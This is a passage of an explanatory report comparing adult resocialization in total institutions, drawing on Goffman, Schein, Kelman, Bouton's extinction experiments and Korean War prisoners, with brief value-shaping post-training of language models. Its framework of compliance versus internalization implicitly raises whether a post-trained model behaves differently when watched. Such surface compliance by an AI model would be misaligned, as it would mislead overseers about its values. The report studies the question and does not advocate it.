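# Adult resocialization in total institutions as an analogue of brief post-training

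## Resocialization, total institutions and the stages of model training

Resocialization is an attempt to replace a person's existing norms, values and habits with different ones. Socialization is the process by which a newcomer to a group, usually a child, learns its language, beliefs and rules of conduct and comes to treat them as their own. It happens mostly through family, school and friends, over many years. Armies, religious movements, cults and rehabilitation programmes try to resocialize people in weeks or months, and those people already have settled views on matters such as authority, violence, alcohol or religion.

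Much adult learning is not resocialization. In the encyclopedia article *Adult Socialization*, Orville Brim wrote that people who know almost nothing about a role need new socialization, while those who know something about it but have it wrong in society's eyes need resocialization. His examples of the latter range from the convicted criminal to the young professional who must give up an idealized picture of the job. In practice, most programmes mix the two. A recruit gains a new skill when he learns to strip a rifle, but he has to drop a habit when he learns to obey without asking for reasons. Evidence that he has become better at stripping a rifle tells us very little about whether he has dropped the habit.

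Brim thought childhood socialization was usually far more effective than adult socialization, partly because a parent has both the child's affection and nearly unlimited power over it. Trainers of adults mostly have neither, so they tend to focus on behaviour rather than motives and values. Mortimer and Simmons (1978), whose work the Indian online-course programme NPTEL summarizes, similarly held that adult socialization deals with more specific norms, such as those of a job, involves more formal relationships than childhood socialization does, and often allows the learner to quit. These generalizations are reasonable, but the evidence for them was thin. Brim conceded that knowledge about the effects of early experience came mostly from clinical case histories, and that there were few good evaluations of adult programmes.

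An organization may also settle for conforming behaviour and disregard its members' values, but Brim warned that such conformity may collapse under stress. Compliance means behaving as required because of reward, punishment or surveillance, without adopting the value behind the behaviour. Internalization means adopting the value as one's own, so that it guides conduct even when nobody enforces it. The two can look identical to an observer while enforcement lasts.

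### Total institutions

The best-known setting for resocialization is the total institution, which the sociologist Erving Goffman named in *Asylums* (1961). He defined it as a place where many people in the same situation live and work together, cut off from the wider society for a considerable time, under a formal administration that runs their whole day. He had done his research at St. Elizabeth's Hospital in Washington, a federal mental hospital with more than 7,000 patients, according to Gould and Howson's *Resocialization and Total Institutions* (2021).

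Goffman contrasted total institutions with ordinary modern life, in which people sleep, play and work in different places, with different companions and under different authorities. In a total institution, people do all three in one place under one authority. Each person does every activity with a large group of others, who get the same treatment and the same tasks. Officials set the timetable, and the activities belong to a single plan that supposedly serves the institution's official aims. The institution also has a basic split between a large managed group, the inmates, and a small staff who go home at the end of a shift.

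The range of examples is wide, and Goffman sorted them roughly by purpose:

- homes for people whom others consider harmless but unable to look after themselves, such as the blind, the aged and orphans;
- places for people whom others consider both incapable and an unintended danger, such as mental hospitals, tuberculosis sanatoria and leprosaria;
- places that protect the community from what it sees as deliberate threats, such as prisons and prisoner-of-war camps;
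- places that exist to get some work done, such as army barracks, ships, boarding schools and work camps;
- retreats from the world, such as monasteries and convents, which often double as training stations for the religious.

Only the last group's description includes anything like a change of values. A total institution is a kind of setting and resocialization is an aim, and either can occur without the other. A cargo ship, for example, can be a total institution even if no one aboard is trying to change the crew's values. Goffman did describe how such places affect an inmate's sense of self, beginning with the loss of the supports it had at home, but his definition doesn't depend on that account being right.

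It makes more sense to ask how closely a place fits the definition of a total institution than whether it qualifies. Jones and Fowles (1984), in *Total institutions*, read the definition as an ideal type, meaning a deliberately pure model against which one measures actual cases. They cited Goffman's own qualifications that none of the features is peculiar to total institutions and that a given institution may lack some of them. Later researchers have applied the term more broadly, to boot camps and religious retreats. Gould and Howson note continuing disagreement about the criteria, since institutions differ in how bureaucratic they are, how closed they are and how they get inmates to comply.

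Basic training closely resembles a total institution. Recruits sleep in barracks, answer to one chain of command and follow a timetable set for them. Goffman included barracks in his list of total institutions, and NPTEL names military boot camps, prisons and mental hospitals as the most common examples. The resemblance is weaker after basic training, when a soldier may live off base with a family, so a study of two years' service covers much more than the enclosed period.

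Prisons are also total institutions, and Goffman used them as a clear example. But a rehabilitation programme inside a prison may take up only a few hours a week. In that case the prison encloses people while the programme teaches them, so a study of one isn't necessarily a study of the other. Many other rehabilitation programmes enrol people who live at home, so those programmes aren't total institutions.

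Residential cults partly fit the definition of a total institution. Members who share a house, a workplace and a daily schedule set by the leader live much as people do in a cloister. But the doors may be unlocked, recruits may leave after a weekend, and recruiters may live the same way as recruits, which blurs the split between staff and inmates. Other members of the same movement may keep their own jobs and homes. Most religious conversion doesn't fit at all, because the typical convert attends services and goes home.

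The non-residential cases are still useful as comparisons. If converts who never left home changed as much as recruits who spent ten weeks in barracks, that would suggest enclosure matters less than is usually assumed.

### The stages of model training

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. It produces whole sentences by repeating this prediction. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. It happens in stages that differ in what text the model receives and what counts as a good output. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes most of the sequence below.

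Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. Developers gather trillions of tokens from web pages, books, code and other documents. The model predicts each next token, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a document might. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

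The next stage is midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialized data. *OctoThinker* (2025) also places it between the two in both computation and data. In this report, it means a late part of pretraining on selected documents, before the model is trained as an assistant. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a different mix of documents. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report that the midtraining mix for the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo 3 models favoured code, mathematics and question answering. They also deliberately included some instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the models for post-training, so the boundary between the two stages is not sharp.

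Post-training covers everything after pretraining that shapes the model's conduct. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers that developers have collected for a set of prompts. As in pretraining, the algorithm raises the probability of the correct next token, but the tokens now come from demonstrations of how an assistant should reply.

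Preference training uses judgments of which of two answers is better. One route is to train a second model, a reward model, that gives each answer a score $r$. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the assumption is

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give an even chance, and a wide gap gives near certainty. Training adjusts the scores until they agree with the recorded judgments as well as possible. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It adjusts the language model itself, so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage began.

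In reinforcement learning the model no longer imitates anyone's answer. It writes its own, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score can come from a reward model, which is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or from a direct check, such as comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running a program's tests. With a reward model, the quantity to maximize is usually

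$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the current model $\pi$'s probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers who use this form deliberately limit how much the late stage can change the model, whereas drill sergeants don't usually work under such a limit.

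Post-training recipes vary. Ettinger and colleagues produced the reasoning version of Olmo 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, mainly to improve the model's skills. Developers also use post-training to instil values, and this is the use that resembles resocialization. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training aimed at an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in the company's "constitution", a document that sets out how the model should behave.

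### The question

Resocialization and post-training are both short, intensive and directed, and both are meant to override parts of a long, broad formation that came before. The difference in size between the earlier and later stages can be larger for models than for soldiers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 had about 45 billion tokens of post-training, less than one per cent of the 5.93 trillion used to pretrain its 7-billion-parameter version.

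Evidence about how long the effects of intensive adult training last might inform what we expect from a small amount of post-training. It might support pessimism, if early formation prevails and late training produces compliance at best, or hope, if a few months in the right setting can redirect a life. It might also have little bearing on models, because a gradient update, the small change to parameters that one training step makes, is very different from months of living in barracks. The broad similarity between the two processes is a reason to look at the human evidence, but it can't establish by itself what post-training will do.

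### Follow-ups, control groups and intention-to-treat effects

Much of the disagreement about resocialization comes down to how people have measured it, and three pieces of vocabulary carry most of the weight.

In a follow-up, researchers measure people again some time after the programme has ended. If they hand out a questionnaire on the last day of basic training, while the sergeants still control everyone's leave, a recruit who has internalized the army's values will give the same answers as one who is merely complying. Asking again five years later distinguishes the two better. The effect is often smaller in the later measurement, a pattern called fade-out. This can happen because the participants drifted back towards how they were before or because everyone else caught up with them, and a single average isn't enough to tell which.

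Follow-ups have their own weakness in attrition, since people move away, refuse to answer or leave the group. If the unconvinced leave a religious community first, a survey of those who remain after three years will find a very devout membership, even if nobody's devotion has changed since they joined.

A control group consists of similar people who did not go through the programme. Without one, a researcher can't tell the effect of two years in the army from the effect of being two years older. Similar people can be hard to find, because soldiers may differ from civilians before training begins. Brim pointed out that organizations often screen candidates for the right motives and values so that they don't have to teach them, and many volunteers screen themselves. Random assignment, by a researcher or through a draft lottery, deals with this because in a large enough sample it makes the two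 groups alike on average in everything except the assignment. Model developers can make the comparison more easily, by copying a base model, training one copy and leaving the other unchanged.

However, people don't always do what they were randomly assigned to do. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between the groups as assigned, whether or not each person took part. An invented example shows why this measure is useful. A prison service offers a course to 500 inmates picked at random and makes no offer to another 500. Of those offered the course, 300 attend and 200 decline. Two years after release, 40 per cent of the group without an offer have reoffended, compared with 30 per cent of those who attended and 45 per cent of those who declined.

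Comparing attenders with decliners gives a difference of 15 percentage points, and comparing attenders with the control group gives 10. Both figures overstate the course's effect, since the men who chose to attend were probably less likely to reoffend to begin with. Of all 500 men offered the course, 180 (36 per cent) reoffended, which gives an intention-to-treat effect of 4 points. This is the only one of the three comparisons that keeps the groups as the coin flip assigned them.

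It also measures the effect of offering the course. To estimate the effect of attending on those who take up the offer, researchers divide by the share of people who attended because of the offer, so 4 points divided by 0.6 gives a little under 7. This step also assumes that the offer had no effect on the people who turned it down. That is plausible enough for a prison course. It is less plausible for a draft notice, because a man who enrols at a university to escape the army has had his life changed by the lottery without serving.

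## Four accounts of what late training changes

Suppose a man who has drunk heavily every evening for fifteen years spends three months in a residential clinic and comes out sober. A follow-up can establish how long he stays sober, and a control group can establish whether the clinic had anything to do with it. Neither tells us what happened to the old habit. There are at least four possibilities:

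- Replacement: the clinic overwrote the old disposition. He no longer wants a drink in the evening, and nothing remains that could come back.
- Overlay: he learned something new that inhibits the old habit, but the habit is still there. The new learning is tied to the clinic, so it weakens in his own kitchen.
- Compliance: he stayed sober because the staff tested his breath and could throw him out.
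- Selection: he had already made up his mind to stop. The men who hadn't left in the second week, so nobody counts them among the graduates.

The division into four accounts is this report's own, and most of the theorists discussed below combined two or more of them. Different accounts can also be true of different men on the same ward, so the practical question is how much of an observed change each account explains.

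Overlay and compliance both predict that the old conduct will return after release, but they differ in what brings it back. If the man was only complying, he should drink inside the clinic too, whenever he can get a bottle past the staff. If the clinic gave him an overlay, he should stay sober there even when nobody is checking, relapse at home among the old cues, and find it easier to refuse a drink when he visits the clinic than at home.

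Selection works through attrition, which can make a group appear to change a lot. If 30 of the 100 people who join a religious community are already firm believers, and 50 of the other 70 leave within a year, the share of firm believers doubles from 30 to 60 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Random assignment can distinguish selection from conversion if researchers also trace the people who left.

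### Goffman on stripping, privileges and adaptation

Textbooks often present resocialization in a total institution as a two-stage process. As Gould and Howson describe it, staff first break down the newcomer's old identity and then build a new one with rewards and punishments, so the process sounds like replacement. Goffman is much less confident that the second stage works.

According to Goffman, a recruit arrives at a total institution with a conception of himself made possible by the stable arrangements of his home life, and he loses their support as soon as he enters. He then undergoes a series of humiliations that Goffman called the mortification of the self. Part of this is the loss of roles, as when a man who was a father, an electrician and a weekend goalkeeper becomes an inmate around the clock. Some of the loss is permanent, because he can't later make up the years he would have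 spent courting or raising his children.

Admission procedures add to the loss. Preserved Stories' *In Asylums (1961) Goffman analyzes the inner workings of total institutions* quotes Goffman's list, which includes taking a life history, fingerprinting, assigning a number, undressing, bathing, cutting hair and issuing institutional clothing. Staff may also engage a defiant newcomer in a "will-breaking contest", punishing him more and more severely until he gives in. Jones and Fowles treat administrative necessity as the overt reason for such procedures and the removal of the person's roles as the real purpose, but Goffman wrote that the mortification is often unintentional. A hospital that shaves people's heads to get rid of lice may have much the same effect on them as a camp that does it to humiliate them.

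Enclosure also removes the protection of having separate audiences. Goffman pointed out in *Characteristics of Total Institutions* that in ordinary life different audiences see different parts of a person's conduct, so few people can test what he claims about himself in one place against what he does in another. A total institution merges these audiences. One consequence is what Goffman called looping, in which staff treat an inmate's defence against some indignity as further evidence against him. A patient who sulks after losing a privilege may find the sulking recorded in his file as a symptom.

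Inmates then live under a privilege system of house rules, a few rewards for obedience, and punishments for disobedience. The rewards return a little of what admission took away, mostly things an adult outside has without asking, such as a cigarette or a cup of coffee when he wants one. Jones and Fowles observe that these petty rewards become enormously important to people deprived of nearly everything else. They also observe that staff may leave some rules unstated, so an inmate can break them without knowing. The release date is often part of the system too, which gives every inmate a reason to look reformed.

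Goffman described four ways in which inmates adapt. In situational withdrawal, an inmate stops paying attention to almost everything around him. In the intransigent line, he openly refuses to cooperate, often only temporarily. In colonization, he builds a fairly contented life from what the institution offers and may come to prefer it to the outside. (Jones and Fowles describe colonization as paying lip service while waiting for independence, which fits the word better than it fits Goffman's description.) In conversion, he appears to adopt the staff's view of him and acts the part of the perfect inmate.

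Goffman thought that most inmates do none of these consistently. They "play it cool", mixing colonization, loyalty to fellow inmates, quiet rule-breaking and apparent conversion in whatever proportion gives them the best chance of getting out undamaged. He called the quiet rule-breaking secondary adjustments, meaning habitual ways of using forbidden means, or getting forbidden things, that get around the organization's idea of what a member should do and be. *Celebrating Erving Goffman, 1983* (1983) treats this hidden life as central to *Asylums* because it shows a self that survives by keeping out of sight.

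If this is right, conduct inside a total institution is poor evidence of conversion. Jones and Fowles note that the authorities accept no adaptation except conversion and may use signs of resistance as a reason to keep someone longer. A sincere convert and a good actor will therefore behave alike. Before he published *Asylums*, Goffman had quoted the psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan on this problem in a footnote to *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959). Sullivan had concluded from a study of "social recoveries" in a large mental hospital that patients often won release because they had learned not to show their symptoms to the people around them.

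Goffman's idea of the self is closer to overlay than to compliance, although he can sound like a theorist of compliance. He held that the self resides in the pattern of social control around a person rather than being a property of the person, and that the institutional arrangement constitutes the self as well as supporting it. On that view, an inmate's institutional self can be genuine while he is inside and still dissolve when the arrangements change.

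In *Asylums*, Goffman wrote that institutions seldom achieve the permanent change they claim to produce, and that when an inmate does change for good, it is often not in the way the staff intended. He allowed religious institutions as a possible exception. He thought released inmates soon forget much of what life inside was like and again take ordinary freedoms for granted. They may also suffer from "disculturation", his term for an untraining that leaves them temporarily unable to manage some parts of daily life. The most durable result may be a changed reputation, because neighbours and employers treat a man as an ex-convict whether or not his values have changed.

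Goffman had little evidence for these claims about release. He did his fieldwork inside the hospital, and his essay on the patient's career leaves out the period after discharge, except for a footnote where he reports that roughly a third of ex-patients are readmitted. That figure is hard to interpret, since a patient may return because the illness came back or because his family refused to take him in.

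Later studies did interview people after they left. Cordilia (1983), in *Making of an Inmate*, interviewed 32 prisoners, then 28 of them again between one month and one year after release. The men had acquired skills for living in prison, but these did not prepare them to organize their days, hold a job, get along with people or control their drinking and drug use. Gould and Howson describe a similar study of five Western men who had left Buddhist monasteries after several years and struggled with money, intimacy and a sense of who they were, although they had been free to leave at any time. Both studies are small and lack control groups. Still, they count against the crudest version of the compliance account, in which people leave exactly as they entered. The men had changed, at least for a while, though the prisoners had not changed in the ways rehabilitation is meant to produce.

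Researchers dispute how far to trust Goffman's observations. Archibald, Kelly and Adorjan (2015), in *From Total Institution to Status Bloodbath*, defend him as a more systematic researcher than his reputation suggests, but they also report the complaint that he mixed his own observations with those of other researchers, laypeople and novelists without explaining how he chose them. A psychiatrist, Weinstein, accused him of siding with patients and ignoring surveys in which most of them were positive about their stay. Goffman preferred observation to interviews because he thought people present their beliefs in self-serving ways, and a patient who reports satisfaction on a hospital's questionnaire could be doing this. That reply is fair, but it can be used to dismiss almost any favourable answer. *Asylums revisited* reports that researchers who returned to the same hospital about twenty years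 later found both institutionalization and secondary adjustments, but doubted that one necessarily leads to the other.

### Schein's three stages

Goffman mainly described places that change people as a by-product of managing them, whereas the Chinese Communist programme of "thought reform" set out to change beliefs. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) tried to explain the programme's effects on American civilians whom the authorities had imprisoned between 1950 and 1956. Edgar Schein alone developed the book's theoretical model, which he adapted from the psychologist Kurt Lewin's description of group change as unfreezing, moving and freezing at a new level.

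Schein started from the idea that a person's beliefs are normally in balance. Other people confirm them daily, and they fit with the rest of what he thinks about himself. An argument against one belief therefore has little effect, because those people and his other beliefs still support it.

Unfreezing upsets this balance. The prisoner no longer hears from anyone who sees him as he sees himself. Interrogators and cellmates insist that he is a criminal, and his guilt and anxiety build up. Pressure alone may just make him more rigid, so Schein added that the prisoner must also see a safe way to change. For example, he might see that a cellmate who confessed is now treated better.

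During changing, the prisoner looks for a new way of seeing his situation. Schein thought prisoners often found one by identifying with a particular person, usually a cellmate further along in the process, whose point of view they gradually learned to use. For instance, once a prisoner accepts that a "spy" is anyone whose information could help an enemy, he can sincerely describe an ordinary letter home as espionage, even though his memory of the facts hasn't changed.

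Refreezing makes the new view stable. The view has to fit with the rest of the prisoner's personality, and the people who matter to him have to confirm it. That confirmation is constant inside the prison but mostly stops after repatriation, when family and friends may find the new beliefs bizarre. In effect, returning home starts another round of unfreezing, this time of the new beliefs.

Schein's sequence therefore predicts that converts who return to a sympathetic circle should keep their new beliefs, while those who return to a hostile one should lose them. This is more useful than a blanket claim that brainwashing works or doesn't, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any relapse can be attributed to incomplete refreezing. To test it properly, a researcher would have to classify the home setting before knowing who relapsed. Schein and colleagues offered many of their assertions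 as hypotheses. Schein's earlier interviews with American prisoners of war returning from Korea had already suggested that captors could change conduct without reaching the changing stage, because most collaboration did not stem from a change of ideology.

### Kelman's three processes

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman ran a smaller, cleaner test. In a 1958 paper, *Compliance, Identification, and Internalization*, he argued that people can express the same new opinion for three different reasons, and that the reason determines when they keep expressing it.

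Kelman traced compliance to a source who controls rewards or punishments, and internalization to a source whom the person finds credible. Identification means adopting an opinion because it belongs to a satisfying relationship with a person or group. A recruit who admires his sergeant may really believe what the sergeant believes, even in private. But he holds the belief as part of that relationship, and it may weaken once the relationship stops mattering to him.

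Kelman tested this in 1954 on students at a Black college in a border state, shortly before the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation. The students heard a recorded interview in which a speaker argued that some private Black colleges should remain all-Black to preserve Black culture, a position most of the students opposed. Kelman introduced the speaker to some students as a man who controlled funds their college depended on, to others as an admired student leader, and to others as a leading expert on the subject.

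The students then filled in three questionnaires. They signed the first and understood that the speaker would see it. They answered the second anonymously straight afterwards, and the third anonymously one or two weeks later in a different setting. Agreement with the man who controlled the money appeared mainly on the signed questionnaire. Agreement with the student leader persisted on the second questionnaire but had shrunk by the third, when the students were no longer thinking about him. Agreement with the expert persisted on all three.

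Kelman's experiment measured an opinion about college policy rather than a deep habit, and its one recorded interview and two-week delay are very different from a year in barracks. But its design does carry over to institutions. Kelman removed surveillance first and the relationship later, so he could distinguish three groups of students who had given much the same answers at the start. In most studies of institutions, people are questioned only once, or surveillance and the relationship end at the same moment, when everybody goes home.

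Identification behaves like an overlay whose relevant context is a relationship, so it doesn't need a fifth account. It should fade when a convert loses touch with the group, even if he still lives in the same place.

### Extinction and the return of old responses

The best evidence for overlay comes from animal experiments. A rat that several times hears a tone and then receives a mild shock comes to fear the tone. If the experimenter then plays the tone many times without a shock, the fear disappears. Psychologists call this extinction, and the obvious interpretation is that the rat has unlearned the connection.

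The simplest form of a well-known model by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972) works this way. Let $V$ be the strength with which the tone predicts the shock. Each trial changes it by

$$\Delta V = k(\lambda - V),$$

where $k$ is a learning rate and $\lambda$ is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't. Starting from $V = 1$ with $k = 0.3$, ten trials without a shock bring $V$ down to about 0.03. The model keeps only this one number, so after extinction there is no trace of the original fear. This is replacement in its purest form.

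Mark Bouton, a psychologist at the University of Vermont, spent decades showing that it is wrong. His reviews, among them *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (2002), bring together several ways in which an extinguished response comes back:

- With time. If the experimenter simply waits after extinction and then plays the tone again, some of the fear has returned. Pavlov had already seen such spontaneous recovery in dogs.
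- With a change of context. In a typical experiment, rats learn the fear in one box and lose it in another with a different smell and floor. Back in the first box, they are afraid of the tone again. This is called renewal, and it also occurs, usually more weakly, when the test takes place in a third box that is new to the rat.
- With a reminder. A few shocks on their own, without the tone, can reinstate the fear of the tone, mainly when the rat receives them in the place where the test follows.

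None of this could happen if extinction had erased the first learning. Bouton's explanation is that the tone now has two meanings, "shock" and "no shock", and that the context determines which one the animal retrieves. A rough way to write this is

$$R = E - cI,$$

where $R$ is the visible fear, $E$ the original learning, $I$ the later inhibition and $c$ a number between 0 and 1 for how well the present situation matches the one in which extinction took place. With $E$ and $I$ both equal to 1, the fear is zero in the extinction box, where $c = 1$. In a box where $c = 0.3$, it is back to 0.7, although the rat has forgotten nothing and learned nothing in between.

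The important claim is that fear learned first usually transfers quite well to a new box, while the extinction learned second does not. If adult values worked like this, a late lesson would be at a disadvantage simply because it came second. The same would apply to teaching a new response in place of the old one. When Bouton and his colleague Carol Peck followed tone-and-shock training with tone-and-food training in a different box, the fear returned in the original box.

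Some procedures can also strengthen the later learning. Bouton and Cody Brooks found that presenting a cue from the extinction sessions again at the test reduced the return of the old response. A sponsor's phone number or a regimental tie might work similarly. Extinction in several contexts has reduced renewal in some experiments but not in others.

Values are very different from a rat's fear of a tone, and the asymmetry has limits even in the laboratory. Bouton's later work found that with voluntary actions, such as pressing a lever for food, the first learning also weakens when the context changes. People can also carry a context with them. Someone who tells himself every morning that he is a Marine doesn't need to be in the barracks to remember it. The experiments show that a response can disappear completely from behavior and still be intact, but not that this is what usually happens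 to political or religious convictions.

### Is a recruit's character already settled?

All four accounts assume that the training works against something already formed. How firm that is may depend on age. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin set out and tested the impressionable-years hypothesis in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989). It holds that people form their basic social and political attitudes in late adolescence and early adulthood, roughly between 18 and 25, and change them much less readily afterwards. In the 1920s, the sociologist Karl Mannheim had made a related argument, that generations differ because events affect people most deeply when they experience them young.

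On the rival view, dispositions are largely settled by the time adult life begins. People's answers to survey questions still vary around a personal baseline, and a war, a new job or a charismatic teacher can temporarily move someone away from it. Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, give this view a good deal of support. The disagreement is partly one of degree, since both sides expect most forty-year-olds to be hard to change and differ mainly about the years just after school.

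Armies, universities and new religious movements do much of their recruiting in those years. If the impressionable-years hypothesis is right, basic training at 19 may be closer to late socialization than to resocialization, and we could infer little from its success about what the same ten weeks would do to a man of 45. The hypothesis also complicates the comparison with Bouton's rats, because a teenager who has never thought seriously about military authority may learn his first lesson about it in the barracks and his second in civilian life afterwards.

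Which flaw in a study is most serious also depends on which view is right. If young adults are still impressionable, it is the lack of a civilian control group, but if they are already settled, it is ending measurement at discharge, before the soldiers have had time to drift back.

The accounts make the following predictions in their pure forms.

| Account | At release | At long follow-up | In a new setting | For dropouts |
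|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | New conduct and values, watched or unwatched | The change persists | The change travels with the person | Partial change, greater the longer they stayed |
| Overlay | New conduct, even unwatched, while still in the training setting | Old conduct partly returns, especially after reminders | Old conduct returns, most strongly in the original home setting | Some change, which fades once they are home |
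| Compliance | New conduct when watched, old conduct in private | No change once enforcement has ended | Depends on whether anyone there enforces the same rules | Old conduct returns as soon as they leave |
| Selection | Those who finish look changed but already differed at entry | Finishers still stand out, but groups assigned at random do not differ | The same conduct they would have shown without the programme | They differed from those who stayed before the programme began |

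## Interviews and head counts: thought-reform prisoners and cult recruits

Fear of "brainwashing" spread in the United States during the Korean War. The journalist Edward Hunter took the word from a Chinese phrase for cleansing the mind and used it in the title of a 1951 book, although Chinese officials more often spoke of thought reform. Some American prisoners made propaganda broadcasts for their captors, and some confessed to waging germ warfare. After the 1953 armistice, the American military sent psychiatrists, psychologists and intelligence officers to interview the returning men in Korea, in Japan and on the ships home. Schein, then an Army psychologist, was one of them.

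### American prisoners in Korea

Schein reported in 1956 that the lessons in the camps were long and repetitive. Prisoners sat through lectures on the evils of American capitalism, then split into small groups that had to discuss the material until they reached the approved conclusion. They wrote their life stories and criticized themselves in front of others for petty offences.

Alongside the lessons, the Chinese broke up the prisoners' social ties. They separated officers and sergeants from the other men, divided prisoners by race and nationality, and moved anyone who began to act as a leader. They held back letters from home, especially encouraging ones. A man who cooperated might get cigarettes or better food. Because nobody knew who was informing, friends stopped confiding in each other. Some treatment was much harsher. The Korean War Educator's *Missing in Action/Prisoners of War* describes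 a box in which guards confined at least thirty American and British prisoners, mainly for "political crimes". The men sat handcuffed and cross-legged at attention until it was time to sleep, and their confinement lasted from a few days to seven months.

Schein concluded that social control had made men collaborate, but that indoctrination had in most cases failed to change their political ideas. The compliance account predicts this, because a prisoner who signs a peace petition to get more food has no reason to keep praising the Chinese once he is on a ship to San Francisco.

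The repatriation figures fit this conclusion. The Korean War Educator lists 7,140 Americans captured and interned, of whom 2,701 died in captivity, 4,418 returned and 21 refused to go home. The 21 who refused were about 0.5 per cent of the 4,439 survivors.

But the 21 are not a reliable count of converts. Some of them had informed on other prisoners and had good reason to fear a court-martial. Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, later wrote that he had wanted an education and a life without segregation, which he knew about well before his captors' lessons. Most of the 21 eventually left China. And a man who had come to believe some of what he heard could still go home because he missed his family.

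The Chinese prisoners held by the other side show how much such a count depends on the conditions under which people choose. Roughly 14,000 of about 21,000 refused to return to Communist China. Many had served in the Nationalist army before the Communists absorbed them, and anti-Communist prisoners who controlled some of the compounds beat men who wanted to go back. Given these conditions, the figures don't show that American lessons in democracy were over a hundred times as effective as Chinese lessons in Communism.

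Qu (2023), in *A Cold Conflict amid a Hot War*, studied the Chinese and American programmes for indoctrinating prisoners of war. The Chinese commissars had expected the American prisoners to be "proletariat brothers" whom Wall Street had deceived, but many of them rallied around the Ku Klux Klan to resist indoctrination. The Americans tried to turn captured Chinese soldiers into democratic citizens, and met the most stubborn opposition from men who followed the code of the Paoge, a traditional secret society. In 1951 both sides decided that their programmes were futile and changed how they ran the camps. The Chinese relied on alienating prisoners from each other and making them police and punish themselves, while the Americans relied on crude violence.

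Qu's history supports Schein's contrast between lessons and control, but it also limits what we can infer from the lessons' failure. The Chinese seem to have put most of their effort into conversion for only a few months, when many prisoners were hungry or ill. The small number of converts shows that this programme failed with these men, but it isn't the result of a determined three-year attempt.

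Chinese soldiers received a much more thorough version from their own army. *Adjustment of Chinese Soldiers to the Communist Demand for Ideological Participation* (Kirkpatrick and Uliassi, 1959) analysed interviews with some who had been captured. A soldier had to know the official ideology, agree with it aloud and use it to justify or condemn the smallest details of his behaviour. He aired his grievances, attended lectures and discussion groups, and criticized himself and his comrades, while the people in charge handed out approval, status and punishment. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi called this an attempt at "re-socialization" and thought a disciplined army was the ideal place for it.

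Even there, how well a man had adapted to the system was unrelated to how loyal he was to it. A soldier might criticize himself in public only to escape punishment. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi, like Brim, noted that an instructor lacks a parent's bond of affection with the learner. They added that the instructor had also grown up in the old culture, so the soldier might wonder whether the instructor believed what he taught.

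The interviews with captured soldiers are good evidence that outward conformity is a poor guide to loyalty. They are weaker evidence that the training failed to produce loyalty, because the men were prisoners of the army they had fought. If loyal soldiers hid their loyalty from the interviewers, that could have concealed a real relationship between training and loyalty.

### Civilians from Chinese prisons

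The American civilians looked more like real converts. When they crossed into Hong Kong after years in prison, some told reporters that they had been spies, that they deserved their punishment and that the Chinese had treated them leniently. There was no evidence that they had been spies, and their treatment had been brutal. They were free by then, so fear of their guards couldn't easily explain what they said.

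Schein and colleagues interviewed fifteen such people, some three to five years after their experience. They looked for people who had felt the full force of thought reform in prison and had either changed or successfully resisted. This was a sensible way to study how change happens, but the proportions in the sample can't be generalized to other prisoners, so the researchers reported types of outcome rather than percentages.

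Almost everyone released from the mainland had made some kind of confession, so cases with no visible influence were very rare. Some people came back tense, restless or numb, without having moved towards Communism. One man felt almost nothing when he heard that his brother had died.

Others had complied without changing their attitudes. Those who had confessed only to things that were technically true tended to be calm afterwards and rather proud of how far they had resisted. Those who had signed confessions they knew to be false often came home ashamed of their weakness and furious with the Communists. Some of them planned lecture tours or books to expose Communism, so the most lasting effect on them was the opposite of what their captors wanted.

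A small group fitted the popular idea of brainwashing. They repeated stock phrases in praise of China and seemed to listeners to be clinging to a façade. Within a few weeks to a year, they began to re-examine what had happened. They could now check their prison lessons against other information, and they came to reject those lessons.

The change lasted in a very few people, who still judged themselves and others by standards they had learned in prison. They felt guilty about small luxuries, worried about being snobbish, and avoided old friends who now seemed selfish or frivolous. Their politics had moved to the left, but Schein and colleagues could find no switch of basic loyalty to the Chinese Communists even among them, and judged them no further left than many leftists who had never been in a Chinese prison. The way they lived had clearly changed, but the political change was modest for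 up to five years of imprisonment.

The interviews also suggest that compliance can lead to belief. One prisoner invented an organization and confessed to working for it because he thought this would get him released. It didn't, and he began to lose faith in himself. "There is something degrading about lying about yourself," he told the interviewer. Each confession made the next harder to resist. Schein and colleagues argued that someone in this position may find it easier to accept that he is guilty than that he lied out of weakness.

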